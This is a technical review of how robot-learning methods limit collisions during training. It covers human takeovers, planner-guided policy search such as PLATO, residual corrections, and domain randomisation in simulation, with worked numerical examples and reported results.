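Luo and colleagues' system, HIL-SERL (human-in-the-loop sample-efficient robotic reinforcement learning), keeps an operator beside the robot throughout training. The operator first steers the robot by hand to collect about 200 examples of a finished task and 1,000 of an unfinished one, which takes around five minutes. A network learns to distinguish the two using camera images and then supplies the reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The operator also records 20 to 30 full demonstrations.

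Training then begins on the real robot. The policy gives ten commands a second while the operator watches. The operator holds a SpaceMouse, a controller that can be pushed and twisted in every direction. During a takeover, the operator's commands replace the policy's. Takeovers are frequent at first and become shorter and rarer as the policy improves.

The program keeps two stores of data, one for demonstrations and one for the robot's experience. Corrections go into both, while the policy's own steps go only into the second. Every training batch draws half its data from each store, which gives the human data more weight. In one task, fitting a memory module into a computer's motherboard, the 20 demonstrations contained at most 2,000 steps and the robot's experience 32,000. By the end, each demonstration step would have appeared at least 16 times as often as a step from the robot's store,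 leaving aside the corrections. The policy learns from these data by reinforcement learning, unlike in DAgger, so it can become better than the operator.

Most of the tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. The longest, in which two arms fitted a timing belt onto pulleys, took 6 hours. Each trained policy succeeded in all 100 test runs. Policies trained only to imitate people, in most cases by HG-DAgger with a similar number of corrections, succeeded in about 50% of runs on average. With 100 successes in 100 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

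To find out how much the human input contributed, the team retrained three tasks with less of it. The figures are success rates.

| Human input | Memory module | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full system | 100% | 100% | 100% |

So corrections made the difference in the two assembly tasks. In the flipping task, where they are hard to give, demonstrations were enough.

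Luo and colleagues report success, the time per task and the share of steps under human control, but not the number of collisions. They mention that training did not damage the delicate computer parts, partly because a low-level controller limited contact forces. The share of steps under human control fell to zero by the end of training, but it doesn't measure collisions, because the operator also takes over when the policy is stuck, and the robot can hit something hard before the operator reacts. Most of the tasks were assembly jobs that required contact, the starting positions varied by a few centimetres, and the team did not test the system in unstructured surroundings. The study therefore leaves open how often a robot trained this way would hit a box on the way to a cup.

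Takeovers also change what the robot can learn about danger. If the operator always steps in before the arm reaches the box, the data contain no collisions. If each rescue then ends with the cup lifted, the critic may give a high value to the approach that made the rescue necessary. Luo and colleagues similarly warn that long takeovers that keep ending in success make the critic overestimate returns, especially early on, and can make training unstable. They advise short, specific corrections.

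One remedy is to treat the takeover itself as information. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, assume that the robot's actions just before a takeover were poor, because the person expected a failure. Their system, Sirius, sorts its data into demonstrations, ordinary robot actions, corrections and the robot actions that led up to a correction. It then chooses what share of the training each group should have, and weights every sample by

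weight = desired share / actual share

If the actions before takeovers make up 10% of the data and should count for only 1%, each action gets a weight of 0.1. Corrections get a high weight. The team reports success rates 27% higher than those of earlier methods on real hardware and 8% higher in simulation. A low weight stops the policy from copying a bad approach to the box, but the policy still has no data linking that approach to a collision.

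### When the corrections are poor

Even skilled operators are inconsistent. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, examined 20 demonstrations in which an operator picked up a decorative knot and hung it on a hook. The operator's commands were similar each time during the pick-up but varied widely where the task required precision, so a policy that imitates every command also learns the operator's clumsy movements at the hook.

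Their algorithm, SiLRI, decides state by state how closely to follow the person. From the human data it estimates the average command β(s) and the spread σ(s), and it tries to keep the policy's command π(s) within a margin that depends on the spread:

distance between π(s) and β(s) ≤ κσ(s)

where κ is a constant. A third network sets a weight λ(s), which rises where the policy breaks this rule and falls where it keeps it. Training then minimises

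[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) × (distance between π(s) and β(s))²] / (λ(s) + 1)

where Q is the return that the critic predicts. A large λ makes the policy imitate the person, and a λ near zero leaves the decision to the critic.

For the arm, this helps if everyone steers around the box the same way, because the policy then has to stay near the human route where exploring is most dangerous. But a wide spread doesn't mean that a place is safe to explore. If half the demonstrations pass the box on the left and half on the right, the spread is wide, so the policy is allowed to deviate a lot, and the average command points straight at the box.

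Zhao and colleagues compared SiLRI with other methods on eight tasks and two types of arm, training each for 40 to 65 minutes. SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. On the knot task, SiLRI reached 100% after an hour, while HG-DAgger fell to 40% as poor corrections accumulated. HIL-SERL never hung the knot without help, which Zhao and colleagues attributed to the larger space the robot had to explore. Objects could be up to 30 cm away along each axis, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier studies, and the gripper could rotate freely. The short training times that Luo and colleagues achieved may therefore not apply to an arm that has to reach across a whole workbench.

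The operator's skill mattered as well. In a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, a skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and an unskilled one needed 125. The team trained each method once with each operator. SiLRI's success rate settled at around 74%, while HG-DAgger's averaged 63% after an hour, with the lower end of its range at 40%.

Other tests were closer to the problem of a moved obstacle. In 15 trials for each method, the experimenters shifted a bin while the gripper was approaching to close its lid. HG-DAgger's success rate dropped from 93% to 7% and HIL-SERL's from 93% to 33%, while SiLRI's dropped only from 100% to 93%. When they moved the knot just before the robot picked it up, SiLRI's success rate dropped from 100% to 53%. These rates don't show how many failures involved hitting something.

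The instructions to the operators show a conflict between learning and safety. After three to five fully guided episodes, the first time the robot goes badly off course, the operator is supposed to let it explore until time runs out. Only if this happens twice in the same place is the operator supposed to step in early in the next episode. An operator trying only to prevent collisions would take over much sooner. However, Zhao and colleagues found that frequent help makes learning less efficient, and Luo and colleagues also observed faster progress when the operator otherwise left the robot alone.

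During these unsupervised stretches, limits on the robot's position provide the protection. In the bin task, the permitted space measured about 21 by 22 by 19 cm. Limits like these keep the arm away from the rest of the room, but they don't restrict the gripper's rotation or stop it from hitting an object inside the permitted space.

### Practising only the parts that fail

Exploring less also reduces the risk. A long task succeeds only if every stage does, so its success rate is roughly the product of the stages' rates. With three stages at 95%, 95% and 40%, the whole task succeeds about 36% of the time. Raising the weak stage to 80% doubles that to 72%, and the robot doesn't need to experiment with the other two.

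Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, built a method called PARTS on this idea. They start from a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, and fine-tune it on demonstrations. Then they freeze it. A person watches it work and picks out the stages where it fails. For each of these, a small second policy learns a correction:

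command = frozen policy's command + bound × mask × correction

The correction lies between −1 and 1, and the bound sets how far it can change the command. A mask of zeros and ones sets which parts of the command the correction can change. When the robot learned to pick up Lego bricks smaller than those in its training data, the mask allowed changes only to the gripper's opening, so exploration could make the robot drop a brick but couldn't push the arm off course. The correction is zero before training, so the robot begins with its ordinary behaviour plus some noise.

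Coding agents (Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra) wrote the programs that decide when a correction should start, whether an attempt has succeeded and how to reset the scene. Nobody took over control of the robot during the training runs. People still reset the scene when the robot couldn't, for example after an earbud fell on the floor, and they checked the success labels in the earbud task.

The corrections improved performance on all three tasks. After 29 minutes of practice, the robot unplugged a cable from one router and plugged it into another in 19 of 20 attempts, up from 10. After 17 minutes, the share of Lego bricks sorted in time rose from 54% to 82%. The success rate quadrupled on the hardest task, putting two earbuds into their case. The average across the Lego and earbud tasks, both done by the two-armed robot, rose from 32% to 61%.

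A rival method that kept retraining the large policy completed the cable task in only 4 of 20 attempts, and it sometimes disrupted the unplugging, which had been reliable before. The comparison left out the human takeovers that the original version of this method uses. The result still suggests that freezing the parts that already work keeps training from degrading them.

PARTS makes exploration shorter as well as smaller, with practice stages of 3 to 15 seconds in tasks of 20 to 120 seconds. But it limits only the distance from the frozen policy's command, so if that policy is already heading for an obstacle, a small correction may not be enough to turn it away. In the cable task, the robot also explores right at the socket, where a small offset makes the plug catch on the housing. Su and colleagues give no collision counts, so the experiments don't show whether small corrections without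 a supervisor are safer than larger ones with a person ready to take over.

### What can one supervisor catch?

A human supervisor's reaction time adds to the arm's stopping distance. Suppose the supervisor needs half a second to notice a problem and move the controller, and the arm brakes at 2 m/s² as before. At 0.1 m/s, the arm travels about 5 cm before it stops. At 0.5 m/s, it travels 31 cm, most of it before it starts braking. A drone flying at 5 m/s covers 2.5 m in the same half-second. Human supervision therefore suits slow arms much better than fast ones. Luo and colleagues ruled out live corrections for the same reason when they taught a robot to knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Each attempt lasted at most two seconds, so they considered corrections impractical and used 30 demonstrations instead.

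The equipment can save some time during a takeover. Operators in the study by Zhao and colleagues pressed a foot pedal to signal a takeover and used a control device whose joints follow the robot arm's. The device is therefore already in the right position when the person takes control, so the arm doesn't jump.

A supervisor's attention is harder to maintain as the policy improves, because there is less to do and people tend to miss rare events during long periods of watching. Suppose an unsupervised policy would collide in one episode out of 20 and an alert supervisor prevents 90% of these collisions, so that one episode in 200 ends in a collision. Later the policy has become ten times safer, but the tired supervisor prevents only half of the remaining collisions. The rate is now one in 400, only half of what it was before the policy improved. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues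 report how many takeovers came too late, so their results can't show how large this effect is in practice.

The time people must spend is easier to estimate. The 12 skills that Luo and colleagues trained separately took almost 24 hours in total, and each new task starts from scratch. That is practical in a laboratory, but a company with a hundred robots would need a hundred supervisors. Sirius takes even more of people's time, because a person keeps watching while the robot does its actual work.

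One supervisor could look after several robots if each robot called for help when it needed it. Liu and colleagues chose instead to let the person decide when to take over, to make sure tasks succeed. A robot that calls for help has to recognise danger in time, which an unfinished policy does badly. Calls can also overlap. If ten robots each need help 2% of the time, independently, about one call in six comes while another robot also needs help.

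## Can a planner do the exploring while the policy learns?

Unlike a human supervisor, a planning program can compute new commands many times a second for as long as training lasts. Several research groups have therefore let a planner control the robot during training while a neural network learns to copy its commands. The network doesn't move the robot during this time, so its mistakes can't directly cause a collision.

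Training a policy can be useful even when a planner can already do the task, because planners usually need the exact positions of the robot and the obstacles. A laboratory can measure these with motion capture, in which fixed cameras track markers on each object, but this is rarely possible in a warehouse or a kitchen. Planning is also slow. In *Deep Learning Quadcopter Control via Risk-Aware Active Learning*, Andersson, Wzorek and Doherty (2017) trained neural networks to control a 27-gram quadrotor (a drone with four rotors). Their largest network computed a command in about 1 ms, more than 50 times faster than the planner that supplied its training data. They also ran a trained policy on the drone's own microcontroller.

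### Guided policy search

The simplest approach is to record the planner and train a network on the recordings. Andersson and colleagues tested such a network in a 20-minute simulation where an obstacle moved unpredictably, like a person walking through the drone's workspace. The network had nine collisions, while the planner had none. Copying errors can build up over a flight, just as they do with human demonstrations. DAgger reduced collisions to zero, but it normally lets the partly trained network fly during training. The team also reached zero by changing only the training data. They added a little noise to the recorded states and made examples from within a metre of an obstacle ten times as likely to be kept.

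*Guided policy search*, which Sergey Levine and Vladlen Koltun introduced in 2013, adapts the planner to the network instead:

1. Use a dynamics model to find trajectories with a low cost, starting from several positions. The cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so a trajectory that comes close to the box has a high cost.
2. Run these trajectories on the robot and record the sensor readings and commands.
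3. Train the network to produce the same commands from the sensor readings.
4. Add a penalty to the cost for disagreeing with the network, and go back to step 1.

Suppose that, without the penalty, the best path past the box includes a sharp swerve that the network copies badly. With the penalty, the planner switches to a gentler curve that is slightly longer but easier to copy. Over several rounds, the planner and the network converge on the same behaviour. The training data then cover the states the network will reach when it controls the robot.

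The usual measure of disagreement is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as the first gives more probability to outcomes that are unlikely under the second. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and averages a distance d apart, it equals d²/(2σ²). If the commands have a standard deviation of 5 mm, averages 5 mm apart give a divergence of 0.5, and averages 10 mm apart give 2.

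*Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search* (Levine, Wagener and Abbeel, 2015) applied the method to a real PR2, a two-armed research robot, without a ready-made dynamics model. The robot ran its current controllers, and a program fitted a linear model to the recorded motion at each time step, then used these models to compute better controllers. Because each model is accurate only near the recorded motion, the new trajectories had to stay within a set KL divergence of the old ones. The robot learned skills such as stacking tight-fitting Lego blocks and screwing caps onto bottles, with only minutes of practice.

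This limit keeps each change small, but it doesn't account for obstacles. If the old path passed close to the box, a small change is enough to make the robot hit it. The PR2's tasks required contact anyway, but a single bad trajectory may destroy a drone.

### Why replanning tolerates a wrong model

Model predictive control (MPC), which SAVED also uses, copes with an inaccurate model by replanning from the newly measured state after each command. A plan typically covers 10 to 100 steps, but the robot executes only the first command.

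Suppose the arm's joints sag, so that each command leaves the gripper 1 mm closer to the box than the model predicts. If the arm follows a fixed plan without corrections, the gripper is 10 cm off course after 100 commands. MPC instead starts each new plan from the measured position. If the first command of each plan removes a tenth of the current deviation, the deviation settles at 1 cm, where the 1 mm correction cancels the 1 mm of new error. MPC doesn't correct the model, but it reduces the safety margin the arm needs from 10 cm to a little over 1 cm.

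This works only if the error becomes visible in time. If the model overestimates how hard the arm can brake, the measured positions and speeds match the predictions until the arm starts to brake, and by then it may be too late. The planner must also look far enough ahead. If the arm is moving at 1 m/s and needs 35 cm to stop, a planner that looks 0.3 s ahead first predicts a collision when the box is 30 cm away, which is too close for the arm to stop.

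### A drone with the wrong rotor speeds

Zhang, Kahn and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Control Policies for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles with MPC-Guided Policy Search*, tested how much replanning helps when the model is wrong. A simulated 1.5 kg quadrotor learned to fly around a pillar one metre wide and along a hallway five metres wide. The planner received the quadrotor's full state. The network received its orientation and speeds but, instead of its position, 30 laser distance readings from the half-circle in front of it.

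The team compared three ways of flying the drone during training, all with a penalty for disagreeing with the network:

- *Fixed trajectories.* A program computed each 7.5-second trajectory in advance, together with rules for correcting small deviations.
- *Simple MPC.* The planner minimised the task cost over a short period and replanned at every step.
- *Full method.* A program computed a long trajectory in advance, and MPC then kept the drone close to the states along it. The long trajectory made up for the short period that MPC looks ahead.

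In the most informative test, the two rotors on one side of the drone turned at speeds 8% different from those in the model. Training consisted of 360 flights in the pillar task and 120 in the hallway task. Touching the ground or flying over an obstacle also counted as a crash. After training, the team tested each policy in harder surroundings, either a forest of pillars or a winding hallway.

| Task | Who flew during training | Crashes in training | Average test flight |
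|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar | Fixed trajectories | 46 | 60 s |
| Pillar | Simple MPC | 0 | 56 s |
| Pillar | Full method | 0 | 96 s |
| Hallway | Fixed trajectories | 76 | 26 s |
| Hallway | Simple MPC | 0 | 51 s |
| Hallway | Full method | 0 | 29 s |

With fixed trajectories, the drone crashed in about one in eight training flights around the pillar and nearly two in three in the hallway. The built-in corrections didn't prevent this because the program had derived them from the same wrong model and only for small deviations. With replanning, the drone didn't crash in any of 120 flights, though the true crash rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, at 95% confidence.

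Neither MPC version crashed during training, but in the hallway the simple version's final policy flew almost twice as long as the full method's. The difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in the 20 test flights, though another training run might have turned out differently.

Replanning mattered less when the model was accurate. The fixed trajectories then led to one crash in the pillar task and none in the hallway, and their policies had the longest average test flights in both. When Zhang and colleagues rounded every model parameter to one significant digit, the fixed-trajectory version crashed too often to finish training, while the full method still had no crashes.

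These experiments took place in simulation, where a program can easily return the drone to the same starting positions for every round. The method requires such resets, which can be slow or impossible on hardware. For example, a robot learning to move through a crowd would need everyone to walk the same way again.

### PLATO: adapting the planner to the learner

The same researchers removed this requirement a year later. Kahn, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *PLATO*, let the drone fly continuously and adapt its behaviour to the network's at every step. The name stands for Policy Learning using Adaptive Trajectory Optimization. At each step, the planner looks for the controller π that minimises

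J(π) + λ × KL(π ‖ π_θ)

Here J(π) is the expected cost of the rest of the task, including the cost of coming close to obstacles. The network's current policy is π_θ, and λ sets how strongly the planner imitates it.

The algorithm makes two plans at every step:

1. Measure the full state and record the robot's own sensor readings.
2. Plan with the KL penalty, and execute the first command.
3. Plan again from the same state without the penalty, and store that plan's first command with the sensor readings. The robot doesn't execute this command.
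4. After a set number of steps, retrain the network on all the stored pairs. Then continue with the updated network.

The plan with the penalty takes the robot to places where the network would tend to go, and the plan without it supplies the right command for each of those places. DAgger collects similar data by letting the network control the robot, but in PLATO the planner chooses every command during training.

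A simplified example shows how this protects the robot. Suppose the best path for the gripper goes straight ahead, while the network's command would take it 4 cm to the left. Let the task cost be c times the square of the sideways movement, and let the penalty be λ times the square of the distance from the network's command. The planner then moves the gripper

4 cm × λ / (c + λ)

to the left. In free space, where c = 1, a λ of 1 gives a movement of 2 cm. Next to the box, the task cost rises more steeply. With c = 9, the gripper moves only 0.4 cm, so the planner automatically follows the network less where following it would be dangerous. But if λ is 36, the gripper moves 3.2 cm even there, and it hits a box that stands 3 cm away.

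Kahn and colleagues therefore start with λ = 0 and raise it until the cost of the planner's flights begins to increase. At λ = 0, PLATO is the same as copying an ordinary planner. As λ grows without limit, it approaches a version of DAgger in which the network controls the robot after the first round. The team found that a fairly broad range of values in between produced successful policies.

### The canyon and the forest

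The experiments again used a simulated quadrotor. In one environment, it flew at 6 m/s through a canyon that changed direction by up to 45 degrees every half metre. In the other, it flew at 2 m/s through a forest of trees one metre thick and on average 2.5 metres apart. The network received either laser readings or a greyscale image of 5 by 20 pixels. Kahn and colleagues trained ten policies with each method, in two-minute rounds of flight.

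PLATO averaged less than one crash per round, about the same as an ordinary MPC planner that ignored the network. With DAgger, crashes became common once the network had a larger share of control. The team tried four schedules for handing control to the network, and choosing the schedule carefully reduced crashes. Some versions of DAgger eventually produced policies about as good as PLATO's, but they learned more slowly and crashed much more in training.

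In another test, the drone moved from the canyon to the forest halfway through training. A policy that has only seen the canyon can't fly through the forest, so the methods that let the policy steer could not cope with the change. PLATO still averaged less than one crash per round, because the planner knew where the trees were. Similarly, a camera-based policy that has flown well on every other floor of a building may crash as soon as it enters a floor with walls of a different colour.

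Less than one crash per two-minute round could still be a high rate for a real drone, since an average just below one would mean nearly 30 crashes an hour. That is far fewer than the roughly 290 an hour for the drone that Gandhi and colleagues crashed on purpose, but it could still destroy an expensive machine on the first day. Crashes remain possible partly because PLATO's planner has a cost function that penalises coming too close to an obstacle but does not forbid contact.

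### What PLATO's theorem guarantees

Kahn and colleagues also proved a limit on the cost of the final policy. Let T be the number of steps in the task. Let δ be the most that one wrong command can add to the total cost if the best planner takes over immediately afterwards. Two KL divergences also matter. The copying error, ε_copy, measures how far the network is from the planner's best commands. The gap, ε_gap, measures how far the planner that controls the robot is from the network. Then

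cost of the policy ≤ cost of the best planner + δT√ε_copy + δT(T + 1)√ε_copy × √ε_gap

The middle term covers mistakes in states where the network has training data. The last term accounts for the somewhat different states the network will reach on its own, a difference that can grow with every step. If the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T², the last term grows with T instead of T². The whole bound then grows linearly with the length of the task, as DAgger's does, although the network never had to control the robot.

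The theorem does not limit crashes during training. It applies to the policy, whose copying error is large in early rounds, so the bound is weak when the robot most needs protection. As with DAgger, the bound is also weak near an obstacle, where one wrong command can make a collision unavoidable, which makes δ large.

The condition on the gap also conflicts with safety. For a flight of 150 steps, 1/T² is about 0.00004. If the planner's and the network's commands follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, a KL divergence this small means that their averages differ by less than 1% of that standard deviation. The planner then has to do almost exactly what the network would do, even if the network is steering towards a tree. The theorem fixes only how the gap must shrink as tasks get longer, so it allows a larger gap. But making the gap 100 times larger multiplies the last term by ten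 and still keeps the planner's average command within about 9% of a standard deviation of the network's.

The team chose λ by watching the flights' cost-function values, which doesn't enforce the theorem's condition. The low crash rates therefore come from a planner that could choose different actions from the network's near obstacles, while the guarantee requires the planner to stay very close to the network's actions everywhere.

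The proof also has a weak step. It assumes a small copying error only for states in the training data, but then applies the same limit to every state the network might reach. Without this step, the last term loses its factor √ε_copy. The bound still grows linearly with T, but better copying can no longer make it small.

### Training on a real quadrotor

In *Sample Efficient Learning of Path Following and Obstacle Avoidance Behavior for Quadrotors*, Stevšić, Nägeli and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to hardware. They trained a policy on a Parrot Bebop 2, a small commercial drone, to follow a rough route and swerve around obstacles on the route.

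The training material was just 12 short example paths. Some returned to the route at a 45-degree angle. Others started to swerve three metres before a thin pillar and passed 1.5 metres from it. Simple geometric rules were enough to draw these paths because the planner computed how the drone could follow them.

The planner follows a path without a timetable. Leaving out a technical term and a small charge for strong commands, its cost at each step is

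K × (distance from the path)² − β × (progress along the path)

where K and β are weights. A planner with a timetable tries to be at a certain point at a certain time. If a gust holds the drone back, that planner speeds up to catch up, so the right command at a given place depends on the clock. The network has no clock among its inputs, which makes such data ambiguous. Without a timetable, the same state always leads to the same command.

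Training alternates between two kinds of flight. In one, the planner follows an example path. The other provides the exploration. A program simulates where the current policy would take the drone over the next several steps, and the planner balances flying towards those predicted positions with staying near the example path. After each flight, the planner computes what the right command would have been in every recorded state. PLATO compares the planner with the network only at the current step, because it cannot predict future sensor readings. Stevšić and colleagues could predict them because they knew where every obstacle stood.

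The weight K determines how far the drone may stray. The table shows how K affects the team's measure of distance from the desired path (lower is better).

| Who flies during exploration | Deviation in training | Deviation in the test | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The half-trained policy | – | – | In training |
| Planner, K = 0.1 | 2.75 | 1.99 | In the test |
| Planner, K = 10 | 1.38 | 0.84 | None |
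| Planner, K = 25 | 1.02 | 2.55 | In the test |

When the half-trained policy flew alone, it collided and the team could not finish training it. With the planner in control, collisions occurred only in the tests, at both extremes of K. The highest K kept the drone closest to the examples during training but gave the worst test result, because with so little exploration the network had seen too few deviations to learn how to correct them.

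Path following also helped in simulation. On a 200-metre course with obstacles about three metres apart, the resulting policy flew an average of 183 metres, compared with 42 metres for a policy trained with a timetable-based planner. In tests with the real drone, three obstacles stood directly on a circular route. The policy completed the course every time without a collision, and also avoided slowly moving people. Stevšić and colleagues don't report how many flights these tests included, so the results don't yield a collision rate.

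The protection during exploration depends on the space around each example path being free of obstacles. K discourages the drone from leaving this space but sets no hard boundary, and the planner would not detect a chair that someone pushed into it. In simulation, the policy collided when an obstacle crossed its route at 0.7 m/s, and it began to produce invalid commands when the pillars were 50% wider than in training. The team states that a neural network of this kind is not formally guaranteed to avoid obstacles.

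### What the planner has to know

All the planners in these drone studies used *privileged information*, which is information that the finished policy does not get. It includes the robot's exact state and the position of every obstacle. During training, it may come from motion capture, a better satellite receiver or a simulator.

Privileged information protects the robot in training, but it can produce behaviour that the policy can't safely copy. A planner that has the box's position to the millimetre may choose a path that passes one centimetre from it. If the policy's camera can locate the box only to within two centimetres, a policy that copies that path will sometimes hit the box. The planner should therefore leave enough clearance to allow for the error in the policy's sensors, even if its own information would allow less.

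Giving the policy more information doesn't necessarily make the planner easier to copy. Kahn and colleagues trained one policy on the exact state and a map of nearby obstacles. It did substantially worse than the policy that used raw sensor readings, because the right command was harder to learn from that form of input.

The hardware tests by Stevšić and colleagues did not really include this step from privileged information to real sensors. The drone had no laser scanner, so a program used motion capture and the known obstacle positions to calculate what a perfect scanner would have measured. The experiment shows that the policy could control a real drone, with real aerodynamics and delays, but not that it could detect real obstacles.

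Privileged teachers also make mistakes. In *Collision-Aware Humanoid Whole-Body Control under Imperfect Tracking Targets* (2026), a simulated humanoid robot learns to reach and carry things among furniture. One of its teachers receives the exact shape of the furniture, the size of any object in the hand and signals of contact with the upper body. Depending on the test, the teachers completed between 81% and 100% of their tasks without a collision, so a policy that copied them perfectly would still collide in the hardest tests.

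Finally, the planner needs a usable dynamics model. Engineers can derive one for a drone from the laws of motion and the maker's specifications, but they often can't for an arm handling unfamiliar objects, because the objects' weight and friction are unknown until the arm has touched them. These requirements may partly explain why so few results come from hardware. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists 16 studies in which an MPC planner acts as an expert for a learning policy, and only three report real-world experiments.

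### Planners as teachers in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses planners as teachers but has moved most of the training into simulators. In *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* (2025), the teacher is a *robust tube* planner, which assumes a limit on the size of disturbances and keeps enough margin for the robot to stay within a tube around the planned path. A small network learned from about ten simulated demonstrations. For each time step of the first demonstration, a program added 100 to 200 examples of nearby states and the commands for them. These examples replace exploration, because the robot doesn't have to leave the path for the policy to learn how to return to it. The policies that worked best on the real robot came after only three to six demonstrations.

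*Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a direct descendant of guided policy search. Its planner tries many random variations of a plan in a simulator and averages them, giving much more weight to those with high rewards. In each round, the planner searches for better command sequences from situations that come up in training, and the network then learns partly from these commands and partly by trial and error in the simulator. A new sequence enters the training data only if it scores clearly better than the plan the search started from.

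To measure what the repeated searches contribute, the team also trained policies with a planner that helped only at the beginning. A camera-based policy for a trotting four-legged robot reached a return of about 16,000 with the repeated searches and 11,000 without them. The team then combined several policies into one and ran it on a real Unitree Go2 robot without further training. Using its own depth camera, the robot crawled under a beam, trotted on and climbed over a box. The team reported no success rate or collision count for this demonstration. The method also needs a simulator that can calculate how a small change in a command affects the result, and Liu and colleagues have not yet tried it on complex manipulation.

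Other groups use the planner's output without having the network copy its commands directly. In *Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) base part of the reward on the planner's trajectories, so a simulated humanoid gets more reward when it follows them. They wrote a faster planner for graphics processors, because running an ordinary one for many simulated robots would have slowed training too much. They also tested the resulting skills on hardware.

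*Residual MPC* (2025) keeps the planner running after training and adds a learned correction to its commands 100 times a second. The training reward discourages collisions between the robot's own limbs, which are hard to describe in a planner's equations. The researchers tested the combination on a real humanoid. But according to the survey of MPC and reinforcement learning, changing a planner's commands in this way may make them unsafe.

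### When the planner has to learn too

In other research, the planner starts without a model and learns one while it controls the robot. The policy suggests plans, and a critic estimates what will happen after each plan ends. The planner chooses the commands, and the resulting data train the model, the policy and the critic. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, point out that an error in one part can therefore affect what data the robot collects next. For example, if the critic overrates a position right next to the box, the planner will steer the arm there.

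The PL-MPC system uses several critics to estimate the value of a plan's end point and lowers the estimate when they disagree. This makes the planner less likely to head for places that look good only because the robot has little data on them. The system also learns more from the rewards that followed each action and gives successful episodes more weight. On a simulated hurdle task, these changes together raised the average return from 199 to 466, still well below the benchmark's target of 700. But on a running task, the return fell from 852 to 658. On a real KUKA arm, a policy trained entirely in simulation fitted a wrench around a nut, and it succeeded more often than the earlier system PL-MPC builds on.

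That earlier system, *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), reverses PLATO's central idea by penalising the policy for departing from the planner and leaving the planner free. The paper argues that tying the planner to the policy harms exploration and slows learning. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) warns that a policy that copies the planner too closely can settle too early on a mediocre solution, and that many of the stored plans come from older, worse versions of the planner.

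A free planner is clearly better for avoiding collisions, because a bad policy can't pull it towards an obstacle through a penalty. But PLATO's approach of tying the planner to the policy is useful because it collects data where the policy goes wrong. Neither arrangement helps much in the first hour if the planner's model is untrained. PLATO's planner could avoid trees from the first flight because it began with a model of the drone and the position of every tree. A planner that has to learn how the arm moves, or what happens when it touches the box, needs initial data, and the KUKA arm's initial data came entirely from a simulator.

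## Can the collisions happen in a simulator or a learned model instead?

Many teams use a simulator for all of the policy's trial and error, not only for a planner's first data, so collisions during training damage nothing. The real robot then runs a policy that has never controlled hardware, and any mismatch between the simulator and the robot can cause a collision.

### Training on thousands of slightly different robots

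A simulator that copies one robot as exactly as possible produces a policy tuned to that copy. *Domain randomisation* instead gives each simulated robot slightly different physics, so that the policy has to work on all of them. Let ξ stand for the masses, friction, delays and other settings of one simulated robot, and J(π, ξ) for the expected return of policy π on that robot. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

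average of J(π, ξ) over all ξ in the chosen ranges

If the ranges are wide enough, the real robot should behave like one of the simulated ones.

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained walking policies for two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, on one graphics card. They simulated thousands of robots at once and varied their mass, the friction of the floor, the delay before each command took effect, and how strongly the motors corrected position errors. They also shoved each simulated robot every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder version. An episode ended when the torso or another part besides the feet touched the ground. All the early falls happened in simulation, before the team ran the policies on the real robots.

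The ranges can be wide. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the friction coefficient varies from 0.2 to 1.5, the body can be up to 2 kg lighter or 5 kg heavier than the real one, and its centre of mass can shift by 10 cm in any direction. Even so, the first hardware runs often reveal something the ranges missed. *HuMBLE* (2026), another walking system, held the G1's ankles too stiffly, so its developers added rough ground to the simulation to correct this. Seo and colleagues say it is normal to deploy a policy, find a mismatch and retrain, so they wanted training to take only minutes.

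Success on one robot can carry over to others of the same model. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows ten of the company's humanoids walking with the same network. The company acknowledges that a policy trained in simulation is guaranteed to work only on the simulated robots.

These policies learn not to fall, and varying the floor's friction does not train them to avoid a box. For an arm that must stop in front of a box, a team could vary the braking instead. Suppose the arm again moves at 1 m/s and reacts after 0.1 s, but its braking is equally likely to be anything from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s². The simulated arm with the weakest brakes needs 43 cm to stop, and the one with the strongest needs 30 cm. A policy that always starts braking 40 cm from the box hits it with about 17% of the simulated arms. Because training maximises an average, it can still produce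 this policy if the penalty for collisions is small and later braking saves time. If the real arm brakes at only 1.2 m/s², outside the simulated range, it hits the box at about 0.45 m/s even under a policy that starts braking at 43 cm.

A policy with a short memory can do better by estimating the braking strength from how the arm responded to recent commands and braking earlier on a weak arm.

### Which errors survive the transfer?

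Randomising a simulator's physics compensates better for a wrong value, such as a mass that is 10% too low, than for a wrong equation. For example, the review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a 2018 study of four-legged robots in which varying the physics was not enough, and the team first had to build a better model of the motors. *AGILE* (2026), which describes a training system for humanoids, likewise lists motor models and contact dynamics among the main causes of failure during development.

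*CLASH* (2026) replaces the simulator's simplified collision calculation with a learned one and corrects it using about ten real collisions. Policies trained this way succeeded twice as often at a task that required a series of pushes. Ten collisions are easy to collect, but they provide data only on the objects involved.

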